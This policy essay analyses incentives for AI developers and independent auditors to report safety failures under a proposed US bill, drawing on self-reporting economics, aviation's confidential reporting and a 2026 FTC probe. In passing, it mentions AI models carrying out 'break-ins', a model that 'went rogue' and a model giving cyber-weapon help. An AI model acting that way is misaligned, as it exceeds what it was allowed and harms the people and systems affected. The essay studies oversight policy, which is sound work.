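Developers restrict what auditors see even without a duty to report. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. The U.S. House bill would make this harder for the largest companies, which would have to give an IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Any security restrictions would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

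Developers are therefore most likely to avoid the duty when they can cancel an audit or choose not to commission it. Extending the duty to voluntary practice audits, as the US food rule does, would close a gap in reporting but might lead some developers to stop paying for those audits. Lawmakers should first make sure that a compulsory audit covers the same dangers.

### Why lighter penalties can bring in more reports

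Economists have a general argument in favour of reporting duties. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model people who have broken a rule and must decide whether to tell the authority. Let *p* be the probability that the authority will examine someone who stays silent, *s* the penalty it then imposes, and *r* the penalty for those who report themselves. If only the expected cost matters, a person reports when

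*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

For example, if the chance of an examination is 10% and the penalty is $10 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $1 million. A company that has broken the rule will report itself if doing so costs $1 million or less.

In the basic model, setting *r* at exactly $1 million leaves a company's average cost of breaking the rule unchanged, so the number of violations stays the same. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine companies that have confessed, and compliance improves if it spends the savings on examining more of the companies that haven't. Reports may also reduce the harm itself, as when early notice of a toxic spill makes it easier to contain.

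The discount must not be too large. If *r* were only $100,000, every violator would report, but breaking the rule would cost a tenth as much, so more companies would do it. If the authority's examiners miss 40% of violations, however, a violator that stays silent pays only $600,000 on average, so *r* has to fall to that level to attract reports.

Kaplow and Shavell consider why many people do not report their own violations even when doing so would reduce the penalty. The reduction may be too small, or people may underestimate the full penalty or know that the authority is unlikely to catch them. Some do not know that they have broken a rule. This last reason is important for AI, because a developer that never tests a safeguard will not know of any failure to report. Self-reporting therefore works only if the law also requires companies to look for failures.

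For an AI developer, *r* includes every loss the company expects after a report, not just a fine. Suppose the company faces a $10 million penalty for silence, the most the FRONTIER Act would allow for ten days' failure to report an incident. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of silence is $1 million. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that a report will lead to a shutdown costing it $500 million, the expected cost of reporting is $5 million, and the company will stay silent even if reporting carries no fine.

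The government could make developers more willing to report by making unjustified shutdowns rarer. An auditor would also help. If the auditor had a 60% chance of finding the incident, staying silent would cost the developer $6 million on average, which is more than reporting would cost.

The FRONTIER Act does not expressly reduce penalties for developers that report their own violations. Its penalties are maximums, so a court could be lenient, but a company deciding whether to report could not count on that. Congress should promise lower penalties for prompt and complete reports, except when the violation was deliberate.

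### How the FRONTIER Act would reward and punish auditors

The rule on revoking an IVO's licence mostly encourages reporting, and even the over-reporting Takáts describes among banks. An IVO could lose its licence over a model it had verified, even if no disaster followed, unless it had reported the failure and the developer had ignored adequate corrections. A vague warning would not be enough to protect the licence.

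The same rule could also discourage an IVO from reporting its own mistakes. Suppose an IVO approves a filter in March and discovers in April that its testers missed an obvious gap. It reports the gap, and the developer repairs it the same day. Read literally, the exception does not protect this IVO, because the failure came from a deficiency in its assessment and not from the developer's refusal to act. Its own report would contain the evidence for revoking its licence. Congress should protect an IVO that promptly corrects its own error, unless the error shows that it is not competent to do the work.

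An IVO could also lose its licence if it departed from its approved methods in a way that seriously impaired its work. This penalty might apply to careless false alarms, but not to those an IVO raised while following its methods.

Under the bill, if a catastrophic risk materialised, victims generally could not sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model. They could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the law and the regulations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. If an attack caused $2 billion of damage but hurt nobody, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately hidden the danger.

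Immunity from liability removes one reason for auditors to report every weak suspicion, and it may be necessary to attract them, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt an auditor. It also removes a reason to search thoroughly, so thoroughness depends more on the threat of revocation.

The immunity covers losses from an actual catastrophe, but apparently not losses from a mistaken warning. If an IVO referred a safe model to the Secretary of Commerce and the developer lost a month's sales, nothing in this part of the bill would stop the developer from suing. A court might well reject a claim over a report that the law required, but the legal fees could ruin a small auditor first. On this point the bill protects an auditor that misses a danger better than one that reports a danger that doesn't exist. Congress could give IVOs the protection from private lawsuits that company auditors have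 under Section 10A, at least for reports made in good faith.

### Making a mistaken report less costly

Several safeguards in the bill would reduce the harm that a mistaken report does to a developer, which would give developers less reason to avoid audits. Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary in confidence, and only staff who needed the information could see them. The bill also exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from federal public-records requests. It does not expressly extend this exemption to incident reports or emergency referrals, although other exemptions might cover them.

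Within 30 days of receiving a regular assessment, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but not findings it merely disagreed with. This rule does not cover supplemental reports, so a mistaken finding in one would be less likely to become public. The bill does not mention exempting the copies sent to state attorneys general from state public-records laws.

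The developer's 14-day reply to a regular report covers only the recommended corrections, and the bill gives the developer no express right to challenge the facts before the government reads them. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Two or three days would be enough for most findings. If the danger is urgent, the auditor should report first and attach the developer's objections later.

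Emergency orders would have the most detailed safeguards. The Secretary could skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem only if the danger was too imminent to allow for either, and would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

The developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse seven days after the hearing decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever came first. The Secretary could not simply issue another one on the same facts.

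Even with these protections, a developer that received a mistaken provisional order might never get an independent ruling before the order lapsed. The Secretary makes the order, chooses the hearing officer and gives the final decision. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

### The June 2026 order under these rules

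The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows what the safeguards might achieve. The table assumes that the Secretary had issued a provisional order the same day and that Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next working day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Officials asked for a fix or withdrawal, then issued the order within hours | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or written reasons for skipping them |
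| 15 June | Both models were offline | Anthropic asks for a hearing |
| 23 June | A customer sued the government | No court could review the provisional order |
| 30 June | The government lifted the remaining controls | The order could still be in force |
| 15 July | Fable 5 had been back for two weeks | Last day for the hearing decision |
| 22 July | Fable 5 was still available | The order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

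The time limits would not have guaranteed a shorter shutdown. Anthropic could have asked the Secretary to lift the order once it had a better filter, and the Secretary would have had 14 days to answer. That might have ended the shutdown sooner, but only if the company had built and tested the filter in the first few days.

The bill would have helped more with the reasons for the order, because officials would have had to identify an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if the assistance is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have pointed out that weaker public models found the same vulnerabilities. That argument might have failed, because a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information does not apply to information available only from other AI models.

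An export control would also have been unenforceable if the government had issued it in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might have argued that its real concern was foreign access to the models, and a court would then have had to decide which reason mattered.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

US aviation has encouraged people to admit mistakes since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

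Pilots who report a violation to NASA within 10 days can also usually avoid a fine or licence suspension if the FAA learns of it in some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's condition well, because radar and air traffic controllers make detection fairly likely and the report removes most of the penalty.

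A voluntary reporting system like aviation's would be harder to set up for AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a description of a model and its safeguards could identify the company even without its name. Outsiders are also less likely to notice a failed safeguard than an aircraft at the wrong altitude, so a developer has less to gain from protection in case the failure is discovered. And because reports are voluntary, their number does not show how common a problem is. A similar system for AI could therefore only supplement an auditor's duty to report grave dangers.

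### Whether the FTC is punishing candour

Developers are now watching how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats companies that have disclosed safety incidents. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the research group both companies had used to analyse incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

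On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The investigation was already public when Anthropic disclosed the false tip to Philadelphia police, so that disclosure cannot have started it. But the demand for testimony came 17 days after the disclosure, and both companies had published detailed accounts of their models' break-ins. An engineer deciding whether to write down a problem could see the demand as punishment for honesty.

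Reports differ on whether earlier disclosures prompted the FTC's investigation. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, write that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) traces it to incidents reported since July. It also cites the technology news site Ars Technica as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were late to report some incidents. Late reporting would be a good reason to investigate even a company that eventually disclosed everything.

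As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company, so it is too early to say that the agency has punished candour. It has authority over unfair and deceptive practices. Penalising a company for misleading customers about safety, or for hiding an incident from its victims, would encourage others to report sooner, but a penalty based mainly on problems that a company had found in its own logs and promptly disclosed would encourage them to keep fewer logs.

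The inclusion of METR could also change how auditors work. If the FTC can demand an evaluator's working notes, developers may share less with evaluators, and evaluators may write less down. The FRONTIER Act's exemption from public-records requests would not prevent such a demand, because it only blocks requests from the public. Congress could add a rule, like the one in aviation, that bars agencies from using an auditor's report to penalise the developer for a weakness the report describes. The rule could make exceptions for crimes and for weaknesses the developer knowingly left open. The FTC could still prove its case from the company's advertising, its other records and its executives' testimony.
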